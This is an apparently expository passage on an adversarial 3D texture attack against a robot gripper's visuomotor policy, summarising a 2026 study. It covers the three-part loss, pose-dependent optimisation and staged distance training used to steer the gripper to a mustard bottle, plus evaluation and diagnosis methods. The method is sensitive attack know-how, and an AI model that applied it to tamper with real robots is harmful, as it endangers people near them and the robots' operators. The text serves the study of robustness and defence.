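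### Robots whose path the attack can change

In the tests on cars and projected patterns, the texture does not affect where the camera goes. A robot with a camera on its wrist, however, bases each movement on the current image, so a texture that changes the movement also changes the next viewpoint. An initial error can therefore grow or shrink as the robot moves.

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on a robot gripper controlled by a visuomotor policy, a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements. The policy is meant to guide the gripper to a can of tomato soup. The attack alters the texture of a mustard bottle to draw the gripper there instead.

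These tests use a 3D object because a flat patch can almost vanish as the camera moves around it. A small patch's apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, to half at 60 degrees off head-on and about a quarter at 75 degrees. An upright bottle looks roughly as wide from every side, but a camera sees only part of its surface at once, so the texture needs an effective adversarial pattern all the way around.

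The attack's loss has three parts. The first rewards movements that point the gripper towards the bottle, and the second rewards movements that bring it closer. The third uses a map of the image regions that most affect the policy's output, and rewards textures that shift this influence from the can to the bottle. Steering the gripper towards the bottle also keeps the texture in the camera's view, so it can continue to affect the policy.

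The texture affects the robot's path, so the distribution of camera poses depends on the texture, unlike in ordinary EOT. Lee and colleagues therefore let the robot move for ten steps in each of four simulated scenes, collect the resulting poses, update the texture, and repeat for 10,000 updates.

Written out, with p_T for the distribution of poses τ that texture T produces, the full gradient of the average loss is

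gradient of E[L(T, τ)] = E[ gradient of L(T, τ) ] + E[ L(T, τ) · gradient of log p_T(τ) ]

where every gradient is with respect to T. The first term describes how changing the texture affects the robot's response at the poses it already visits. The second describes how changing the texture leads the robot to different poses. The update that Lee and colleagues give contains only the first term. Collecting new poses after each change keeps the distribution current, but the optimiser doesn't deliberately choose textures that lead the camera to favourable viewpoints, except through the rewards for approaching the bottle.

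Distance also varies more than in most of the other tests. The gripper starts 25 to 80 cm from the bottle, so the bottle looks more than three times as large from the nearest starting point as from the farthest. The optimisation therefore runs in five stages, moving from distant views, which set the broad pattern, to closer ones, which refine the detail. If the published sampling settings map evenly onto the 25 to 80 cm range, the average starting distance falls from about 72 cm in the first stage to 33 cm in the last.

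The simulated evaluation uses 500 attempts per setting, each lasting 60 steps. Each attempt starts from a configuration where the policy can succeed without the attack, which removes most failures that the attack didn't cause. Lee and colleagues record how often the robot fails to reach the can and, separately, how often it goes to the bottle. They also measure how far each movement departs from the one the policy would have made with an unattacked image. They report that the attack stays effective under varied conditions, transfers to policies it wasn't optimised against and works in the real world.

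An attack's success over a whole attempt can't be converted into a pose tolerance for a single image. Suppose the texture affects the policy only from within 40 cm. A gripper that starts 60 cm away may come within range on its way to the can, and the policy then moves it closer to the texture. Another that starts 50 cm away may move in the opposite direction and never come within range. The useful measure for a robot is the set of starting poses from which it ends up at the wrong object, and how often it does so from each.

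Separating the causes of failure should be easier with a robot arm than with a handheld camera, because the arm's joint angles and a calibrated camera mount give the camera's pose for every image. A tester could replay the recorded path in simulation and compare the policy's movement for each photograph with its movement for the matching render. If the movements agree until the paths diverge, the difference in outcome comes mainly from small pose differences that grew over time. If they disagree from the first image, the cause is more likely to be the printed texture, the lighting or the camera.
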